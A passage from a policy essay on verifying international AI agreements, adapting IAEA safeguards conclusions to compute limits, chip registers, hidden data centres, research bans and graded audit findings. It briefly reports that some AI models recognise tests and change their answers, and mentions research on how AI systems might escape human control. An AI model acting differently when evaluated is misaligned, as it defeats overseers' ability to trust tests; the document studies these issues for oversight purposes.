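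States that start with the same estimated risk can end up with different ones. Suppose every state starts with a 2% chance of having a hidden programme, and inspectors find unexplained uranium particles in one of them. If such particles are five times as likely to appear in a state with a hidden programme as in one without, that state's chance of having one rises to about 9%. The Agency would have applied the same rule to every state, and the results would differ only because the evidence did. But someone would still have to choose the number five, and the state concerned would certainly dispute it.

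The Agency could avoid some of this by reporting only how strong its search for undeclared activity was, rating it high, medium or low as it already does when it samples declared material. Governments could then supply their own starting figures, based on their opinions of one another.

Even a broad description might help a state that wanted to cheat, since a "low" rating would reveal that it had a good chance of escaping detection. Confining the ratings to Board papers would not solve this, because those papers go to every member state, including those under inspection, as the IAEA noted in the 1980s. The risk is smaller for a state without an additional protocol, which already knows what inspectors are not allowed to see. A state with the broader conclusion poses a greater risk because much of the search takes place at the Agency's headquarters, and the state does not know how thorough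 it is.

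## What the same findings would say under an AI agreement

Suppose a group of states agreed to ban very large training runs. In a training run, a developer performs an enormous number of calculations on data to produce an AI model. The agreement would set a compute threshold, the maximum number of calculations allowed in a run. Each state would declare its large collections of AI chips and their uses, and an international inspectorate would check the declarations.

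Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. They used compute thresholds instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood for such a requirement. A threshold is also easier to check, and governments may be much more willing to agree on rules they can reliably verify, as Wasil and colleagues argued in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

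No such agreement is in force. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Their presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits training, and neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

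Researchers have drafted agreements of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs. It acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

### The three findings in AI terms

The inspectorate could follow the IAEA's wording closely.

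| IAEA conclusion | What AI inspectors would have to find | Conclusion under a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities | No indication that anyone moved declared chips elsewhere, misreported their work or ran large undeclared work on them | Declared chips were used as declared, and no declared run exceeded the threshold |
| All material remained in peaceful activities | The same, and no indication of undeclared chips or undeclared runs above the threshold anywhere in the state | No training run in the state exceeded the threshold |
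| No conclusion | Inspectors could not check, for instance because the state refused access or the monitoring failed | None for the state, or none for particular data centres and dates |

A missing conclusion would be harder to repair under an AI agreement than in nuclear safeguards. Uranium still exists after a gap in monitoring, so inspectors who return can measure it again. Inspectors who could not monitor a data centre for a month could still count the chips afterwards, but the chips carry no lasting physical trace of the calculations they performed. The inspectors would depend on stored records, which a dishonest operator could have altered.

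The gap could be short. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. A training run using 100,000 of these chips at 40% of that capacity would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and pass 10^25 operations, one of the proposed limits, in three days. The IAEA aims to check the most sensitive nuclear material every month, but an AI inspectorate would need to monitor a data centre that size almost continuously.

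### Correct and complete declarations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, starts from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. It covers activity that uses thousands of AI chips over several months, and divides the task of checking it into four claims.

| Claim to verify | Relation to the IAEA's distinction | Needed for |
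|---|---|---|
| The declared work took place as declared | Correctness | Both AI conclusions |
| The declared work obeys the rules | Added for AI | Both AI conclusions |
| Nobody did large undeclared work on declared chips | Completeness | Both AI conclusions |
| Nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips | Completeness | Only the conclusion about the whole state |

The added claim covers a state that honestly declares something forbidden, perhaps hoping nobody will notice. Under a compute limit, inspectors can easily check for this by comparing the declared total with the threshold. Checking would be much harder under a rule that models must be safe, because inspectors would need tests that reliably identify dangerous models.

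The division between the two AI conclusions differs from the division between correctness and completeness. Undeclared work on declared chips makes a declaration incomplete, but inspectors would look for it at places they already know about. Similarly, the IAEA includes undeclared production at declared nuclear sites in the finding behind its conclusion about declared material.

If all four claims are true, nobody broke the limit. But a state that wants to cheat needs to make only one of them false, and it will choose the one that inspectors are least able to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors would detect 90% of violations at declared data centres but only 20% at undeclared sites. Their chance of catching a well-informed cheat would then be about 20%, however good the checks at declared sites are. The hidden plutonium scheme described earlier was different, because detecting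 any one step would have exposed it.

Small violations can also add up. If the limit is 10^25 operations, a state could perform 6 × 10^24 on declared chips and as many on undeclared ones, staying below the limit in each place but exceeding it in total. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit as a precaution.

### Six layers of verification

The RAND paper describes six sets of methods, which it calls layers, for checking the four claims. A complete layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so the others would serve as backups.

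| Layer | How it would work | Condition in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they did | Existing features probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how hard chips worked; inspectors rerun samples of the declared work | Technical problems unsolved |
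| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own agencies | Already exists; effectiveness uncertain |

The verification layers that could start soon rely on people as witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project might involve many potential witnesses. A state could still restrict the work to a few loyal people, and it would need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

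The technical layers need much more work. Chips already in use may have security flaws that nobody can repair. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attaching external devices avoids some of this expense, but a precise system might need one for every chip.

The study reviewed the literature, drew on interviews with 18 experts and looked for ways to defeat each method. It found a plausible answer to every problem it identified. That is a reason to fund research and testing, but it is much weaker evidence than a working system that skilled opponents have failed to deceive. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that substantial preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of AI verification to a level that nuclear arms control has managed.

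### Checking declared chips

A chip register would list each chip with its owner and location, much as a nuclear operator lists fuel assemblies. Inspectors would track random samples of chips from factory to destruction, using hard-to-forge identifiers and perhaps cameras.

The IAEA's sampling formula can be used to estimate how many chips inspectors would need to check. Suppose a state declares a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, inspectors would need to check 231 of the declared chips. If 100 were missing, they would need to check 22,763. Inspectors with a register can therefore detect a large diversion by checking a small share of the chips, provided that the operator cannot substitute other chips during the inspection.

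Registers and inspections need little new technology. Baker and colleagues also think counting the hours that chips were available would require no significant research. The difficult part is the chips that manufacturers sold before any register existed.

Inspectors who know where a chip is could measure electricity use to help check what it was used for. If a data centre consumes more power than its declared work needs, or the work seems unusually slow, some of the chips may have been doing something else. This comparison resembles a nuclear material balance, and in both, measurement error can hide undeclared activity. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the typical error in estimating that total is 5%, an invented figure, the error is 1.7 × 10^25 operations. By the 3.29σ rule used earlier for plutonium, inspectors could reliably detect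 only undeclared runs of about 5.7 × 10^25 operations or more.

With a threshold of 10^25, a run several times over the limit could therefore go undetected because of measurement error. Inspectors would need to reduce the error to less than 0.9% to detect a run of 10^25 reliably. A threshold of 10^27 would avoid this problem, since the whole data centre could not reach it in the same 100 days.

Network taps could give a more direct view. Inspectors would compare a random sample of the data passing between chips with what the declared work should produce. Capturing all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that sits beside or inside the chip package. Taps further from the chip are easier to install but capture less traffic.

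Inspectors can test the declaration itself by rerunning samples of the training. The developer saves intermediate versions of the model during training, and inspectors pick random segments, repeat the calculations on chips they trust, and check whether the results nearly match. Exact repetition is difficult because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. Baker and colleagues consider such problems fairly easy to fix. Forgery is a more serious problem. A developer might construct a record that passes the test but doesn't describe the real run, and researchers still need better ways to detect this.

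Developers would also worry about inspectors stealing their models. The proposed solution is a small computing cluster that both sides secure, where inspectors control the equipment and the developer controls what information leaves. In the strictest version, the only information that leaves is a yes or no. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this general kind with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, although the chip features the tests relied on may be vulnerable to a determined state.

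These tools were still immature in late 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further research and testing. amodo, which develops such tools, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims to prioritise.

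An inspectorate set up today could therefore confirm fairly soon that registered chips were where their owners said. To conclude that the chips "were used as declared", it would have to rely heavily on staff, records and intelligence until the technical methods were ready. Reporting these as separate conclusions might be wise at first.

A cruder alternative is to switch off a data centre's chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing, and have them verify that the chips stay off (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*, Existential Risk Observatory). This would work technically, but it would also stop permitted work, and owners would resist a system that relied on it often.

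### Finding undeclared chips

Much of the current stock of chips has no publicly known location. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold 15% of them, or about 3 million. It traced 15.7 million, about 78%, to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to small known companies and unknown owners.

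The 15% figure is a poor guide to how many chips an inspectorate could locate. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and had no power to demand answers, whereas an agreement would oblige owners to declare their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

The size of a site matters most for finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten express size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

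| Site size | Approximate power | If nobody conceals the site | If the owner actively conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Detection much less reliable | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Satellites and aircraft of little use | Inspectors cannot rule it out |

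Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, but the evidence for this limit is thin because it comes from one open study of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain.

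Above 10 MW, the number of data centres to check is manageable. A 2023 estimate put the world total at 335 to 1,325, though this was probably too low even then. The IAEA already works at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller sites a year. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and that includes only buildings known to be data centres.

Inspectors would also need a right to visit suspicious undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. The IAEA's special inspections have also been rare, so governments could still be reluctant to use this power if an AI agreement included it.

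New chips are easier to control than old ones because so few companies make them and their key parts and tools. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the agreement registered every new chip at the factory, a state could hide only chips it had acquired earlier. Its first declaration would then be the most important one to verify, as it was for North Korea's plutonium.

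Even a good search would leave some doubt, because inspectors can visit a declared data centre to confirm that it exists, but no single visit can show that a state has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges for AI agreements.

### A hidden site with 10,000 chips

Take a site at the edge of what satellites can reliably detect, with 10,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

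10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

Some training uses less precise numbers, which can roughly double the chips' speed and would bring the total to about 7 × 10^25.

Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above different limits. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and both Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre at 10^27. The hidden run would be 35 times the lowest limit but only 3.5% of the highest. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit.

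| Limit on a training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

With a limit of 10^24 or 10^25, the inspectorate could not credibly conclude that no run in a state exceeded it. A concealed site with 10,000 chips could exceed either limit within a month, and one with 1,000 could do so within a year. The inspectorate could still give the conclusion about declared chips once it had reliable ways to check their use. It should say that it had no adequate basis for a conclusion about undeclared chips.

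With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the broader conclusion becomes possible. A site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach it, which would give inspectors many chances to find the site. They would mainly need to be confident that there was no hidden site with 100,000 chips. Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers and intelligence might together give them that confidence, though not certainty.

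An inspectorate would first have to account for most of the missing million chips. If these were all as fast as an H100 and contributed to one run, they could perform 10^27 operations in 29 days. The chips probably belong to many owners, but the inspectorate could not base a conclusion on that assumption. It should therefore withhold the broader conclusion for the present stock of chips, even at the highest proposed limit.

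An agreement could instead limit the chips themselves. Miotti and colleagues also propose a ceiling of 10^19 operations per second, which 10,000 H100s reach at full speed, and Aguirre proposes 10^20. Baker and colleagues explain that to verify a cap on what each owner may hold, inspectors would need declarations of ownership and a search for hidden chips. They would not have to know what the chips were doing, so their conclusion about declared chips would no longer depend on unfinished methods for checking use. The search for hidden sites would be just as hard.

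### Limits on research

A limit on training runs alone would not stop AI from improving, because researchers could get better models from the same amount of computation. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore also bans some kinds of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors might check such a ban and describes 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations and five for checking what declared chips do. The last three would keep capable models, algorithms and data from spreading, which is more prevention than verification.

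Research leaves fewer physical traces than a large training run. A study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. A cluster that small is less than a thousandth the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, and Scher knows of no method that could find every such cluster in the world.

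Some facts would make the inspectors' job easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so frontier researchers eventually need far more chips. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, depending on who is counted. A legal ban would deter many of them. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

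Automation weakens these advantages. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, so inspectors will have fewer people to interview and fewer insiders could blow the whistle. But inspectors could monitor AI systems at declared sites much more closely than most societies would allow them to monitor people.

Reviews of the code for large training runs are among the most useful mechanisms that Scher catalogues. A group might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would gain most by using it on a large cluster, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors, probably using AI to read the code, would look for methods that were unknown when the ban began. They could also test new models and investigate any that were more capable than the permitted methods could explain. Such tests can only give inspectors a reason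 to look further, because nobody can yet predict accurately how capable a model will be, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

Whistleblower channels, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements from staff could start without much preparation, but most methods for checking chip use would need considerable research first. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how well governments could verify a research ban.

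An inspectorate could eventually report that it had found no indication of banned research at declared organisations. It could also report no indication of secret research elsewhere, but this would be weak evidence, because a small project would probably escape the search. If the inspectorate concluded from it that no banned research took place in the state, it would repeat the IAEA's mistake with the original small quantities protocols.

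### A fixed threshold loses its meaning

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, eight kilograms, will be about as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is now. But as algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to produce a model with given abilities, so a training run below a limit of 10^25 operations can eventually produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a given ability halves every year, a rate invented for illustration. A model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. A developer training it in 100 days would then need about 360 H100s instead of 2,900. The inspectorate could truthfully report that no training run had exceeded 10^25 operations, even as the models that states could lawfully train became more dangerous each year.

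The parties could lower the threshold to keep up, but that would make hidden runs harder to find. At the same invented rate, a limit of 10^27 would have to fall to about 8 × 10^24 within seven years to prevent the same abilities. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach the original limit and about 23 days to reach the new one. The inspectorate might then have to withdraw the broader conclusion from every state, even if none had changed its conduct. Faster chips would also make hidden sites harder to find, because the same computing power would fit into a smaller building. For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of verification.

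A research ban could slow the decline if inspectors could verify it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. They add that restricting chip manufacturing could extend that time, at considerable cost.

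## Arguments for and against graded findings in AI agreements

Researchers have proposed graded findings for audits of AI companies, and some evaluators now publish how much they could see. This work is the closest thing to a trial of graded findings outside the nuclear field.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for independent audits of leading AI companies. A level describes how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, favourable or not, so they could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Higher levels also cover more of the company. The IAEA's two main conclusions differ in what they cover and do not state how confident the Agency is, whereas an assurance level would give readers some information about both coverage and confidence.

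| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing from outside, plus some company documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
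| 2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the system's internals, computing records, staff interviews | Auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything they did not sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Computing records confirm that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027, given large investments |
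| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company obeyed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027, given large investments |

Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

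The example for level 3 is close to what an inspectorate would want to conclude under a compute limit. But Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party would not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high, and rival governments are likely to be that sceptical. They call level 4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that governments may eventually need it to verify cooperation between China and the United States, but they judged it "infeasible today" when they wrote.

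Even level 4 would probably not support a conclusion about a whole state. Auditors who knew everything about one company could still be unaware of a secret government laboratory, so an inspectorate would also have to search for undeclared organisations.

### Access as part of the grade

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI system one of four overall grades. The lowest is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The other three, in ascending order, are for systems that fail to meet baseline expectations, systems that meet them without evidence of best practice, and systems that also meet best practice.

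The method was tried on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and six experts were interviewed about it. This is early evidence that the method is usable in organisations willing to cooperate, but it does not test how the lowest grade would work against an organisation with something to hide.

Making inadequate access the lowest grade gives an organisation a reason to open its files, since it would get a worse grade for refusing access than for failing the assessment. In an international agreement, the same ordering would be unfair to a state whose data centre lost its monitoring equipment in a fire. It would also repeat the mistake of treating a missing conclusion as the worst grade for conduct. An inspectorate could avoid both problems by reporting access separately from compliance.

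### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had several kinds of access to Anthropic. In June 2026, it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly based on information from Anthropic.

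For the next version, METR (2026) had ten business days of testing access and relied mainly on the company's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Both evaluations resemble level 1 audits.

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

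Readers could not check much of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

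The evaluators lacked evidence in June. By November they had it, but their readers could not see all of it. The redactions gave METR no reason to be less confident, but they made it harder for outsiders to judge whether its confidence was justified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress, so readers were evidently willing to act on it anyway. An AI inspectorate would need to report what its inspectors saw and how much of it other governments could examine.

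### Uneven evidence, and what inspectors can count

The case for graded findings in AI agreements given here is an inference from these proposals and the nuclear record, not a summary of any one source. Its first premise is that evidence about declared and hidden activity will differ in strength. Inspectors can visit a declared data centre repeatedly, but might never find a concealed site with 10,000 chips.

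Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that the nuclear model transfers to AI at all. The paper compares six ways of governing powerful technology and rates the IAEA "strong" on accountability because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Rost argues that AI capabilities "have no equivalent" to these physical measures. Testers can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

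Evaluators of an advanced AI model may also be less capable than the model at the tasks they are testing, a problem nuclear inspectors don't face. Rost cites evidence that some models recognise tests and change their answers. An "IAEA for AI" that did not solve these problems would copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

Defenders of the nuclear analogy reply that inspectors can count chips. Baker and colleagues compare the resources needed for AI development and find that advanced chips are both fairly specialised and physically large. Data and algorithms take up little space, electricity has many other uses, and researchers do not spend all their time on AI. Counting chips would therefore intrude less on unrelated activity than tracking any other resource. Defenders who make this argument are applying nuclear accounting to the equipment and do not claim that anyone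 can measure an AI model's abilities.

Each side's argument holds for a different kind of rule. Counting chips is enough to verify a limit on how many a state may own, but not a limit on training runs. If an agreement bans dangerous abilities, Rost's objection holds even at declared sites. METR, for example, failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5.

It seems to follow that an inspectorate should draw IAEA-style conclusions only about chips and computation, and should report tests of models' abilities separately and say how strong those tests were. Rost's objection also supports some kind of grading, because a plain verdict of "compliant" would claim too much where inspectors cannot prove that an ability is absent.

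Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She expects that the world will probably need shared, enforced standards, including international ones, but she thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence about how AI systems might escape human control, by testing hypotheses as scientists do.

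A limit of 10^25 operations is already precise enough to verify. Grading the findings would not make up for the vagueness of a requirement that developers keep the risk "acceptable".

### What a yes or no leaves out

The second premise is that a forced choice between "compliant" and "non-compliant" would hide differences in the evidence. For example, Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in a private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone told only that the figure was below two could not have known whether it was 1.97 or 1.2.

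Evaluators already give answers that do not fit a yes or no. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. This finding left open whether the conclusion was true, much as the IAEA leaves the question of compliance open when it draws no conclusion. Rost criticizes the nuclear analogy but also uses a four-point scale, because it "preserves more information than a binary one".

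However, the need to protect secrets may limit inspectors to yes-or-no answers, as in the strictest of the confidential tests described earlier, because a longer answer could carry stolen information out of the data centre. Baker and colleagues note that a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal an algorithm or a small amount of training data.

The restriction applies to each test, so inspectors could still build a graded finding from several short answers. They might ask separately whether the declared work took place, whether it obeyed the rules, and whether the chips did any large undeclared work. They could also allow "unable to determine" as an answer. Each three-way answer contains at most log₂3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Daily answers to three questions would therefore release at most

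3 × 1.58 × 365 ≈ 1,730 bits a year

This is about 220 bytes for each data centre, and reaching a kilobyte would take more than four years. The parties would still have to agree on the questions in advance, because a few well-chosen bits can be valuable.

Inspectors can still describe their own work even if a machine gives only short answers. They could publish how many data centres they monitored, for how many days, and how well the tests had performed in trials, without revealing anything about a model. Readers need that information to know how far to trust a "yes" answer.

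Another objection, based on the nuclear record, is that a respectable middle finding may help evaders avoid detection. A state can lawfully decline an additional protocol indefinitely and still receive the IAEA's conclusion on declared material each year. Under an AI agreement, a state with a hidden data centre might accept checks on its declared chips, refuse any wider search, and receive the same middle finding as honest states that dislike intrusive inspections.

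Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of 50 states are hiding chips. If those five and 20 honest states decline the wider search, 20% of the states with the middle finding are cheating. Now suppose that the agreement bars states that decline from importing new AI chips, and that 17 of the 20 honest states then accept the search. Five of the eight states left with the middle finding, or 63%, are cheating. The import ban would make the middle finding a much stronger sign of cheating.

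Some cheating states would accept the wider inspection and try to defeat it. If three of the five did so, they would be 3 of the 45 states under wider inspection, or about 7%, and inspectors would still have to find them. So pressure on the middle group helps only if wider inspection has a reasonable chance of finding them.

A yes-or-no system would have the same problem. Inspectors would have to either call all 25 of the original states compliant, including the five cheats, or accuse all of them, including the 20 honest ones. It would be better to keep the middle finding, publish the reason for it, and make it less comfortable for the states that receive it.

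### Different findings, different responses

The third premise is that governments can respond more sensibly to separate findings. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to unclear evidence, from requesting clarification to imposing partial penalties. The table pairs most of these responses with possible findings by inference from the nuclear cases.

| Finding | Possible response |
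|---|---|
| A power meter failed at one declared data centre | Ask for an explanation and repair the meter |
| Declared work does not match the electricity used | Investigate that site with more samples and interviews |
| Inspectors checked declared chips but could not assess hidden ones | Negotiate wider access and search harder |
| The state refuses access during an investigation | Demand that the chips concerned stay off until inspectors return |
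| The state has repeatedly given inadequate explanations | Impose part of a penalty |

If the inspectorate could report only a breach or no breach, governments would have little basis for choosing among responses such as switching off chips and imposing partial penalties. Switching chips off would assure inspectors that no violation was continuing on them, but it could cost the owner a great deal. Partial penalties are meant to deter a state from carrying out a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones.

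The IAEA draws its safeguards conclusions once a year, which is much too slow for several AI agreements, since a large data centre could exceed a compute limit within days. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

But graded findings don't have to be annual. Brundage and colleagues propose assessing a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing systems continuously. An inspectorate could similarly update its finding on declared chips every day and its finding on hidden sites every few months.

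Baker and colleagues estimate that making a check several times faster typically costs roughly that many times as much, so weekly checks would cost about 52 times as much as annual ones. They also point out that very fast results may be of limited use. If governments need days to discuss a warning, receiving it a few hours earlier may not help much.

Distrust between rival powers is a harder problem. Rost thinks the IAEA loses legitimacy when its results enter political processes that great powers dominate. This weakness would matter more for AI because China and the United States would be among the states with the most to declare, and each can veto Security Council action against itself. Each would also have reason to suspect the other of influencing a common inspectorate.

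States would not necessarily need an international agency to issue graded findings. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance directly, through their own national institutions. Brundage and colleagues want level 4 audits to use several independently selected teams that share no dependencies. Under an AI agreement, a Chinese-led team and an American-led team could report on the same sites, using the same categories.

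Shared categories might then narrow a dispute. If both teams concluded that the declared chips were in place and only one suspected a hidden site, the governments would know that they disagreed only about the hidden site. A single verdict on compliance would hide the teams' agreement about the declared chips, because one team would answer yes and the other no. Shared categories would help only if the teams were willing to report findings that their own governments disliked, since teams that followed their governments' instructions would disagree in every category.

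### Choices for the drafters

An agreement would have to specify who draws the conclusions and who decides whether a state has committed a breach. The IAEA gives the first task to its Secretariat and the second to its Board. This division seems worth copying because the location of chips is a question of fact that governments cannot settle by voting. The division would protect the conclusions only if the inspected state could not rewrite them.

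Current AI evaluations do not always meet that condition. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 before METR signed off on it. It could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a state held such a veto, other governments would see only the findings it was willing to release. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, which is a sensible rule for states too.

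Drafters would also have to decide whom a finding is about. Private companies own many AI chips, and a company might break the limit without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice. If a government failed to report one, the other parties could treat the failure as a sign of complicity.

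Another choice is whether missing access triggers a response. Rost notes that when AI companies decline to give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Kim and colleagues would at least record the missing access in the grade. Brundage and colleagues go further. They want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow. Disputes would go to arbitration. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

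Defining refusal of access as a separate breach looks like the better option. Inspectors would only have to show that the state owed them access and withheld it, without guessing what it was hiding. The agreement could exempt accidents and armed attacks but set a deadline for restoring access afterwards. Iran's case suggests why the deadline matters. The interruption there began when inspectors were withdrawn for their own safety, and it continued for more than a year.

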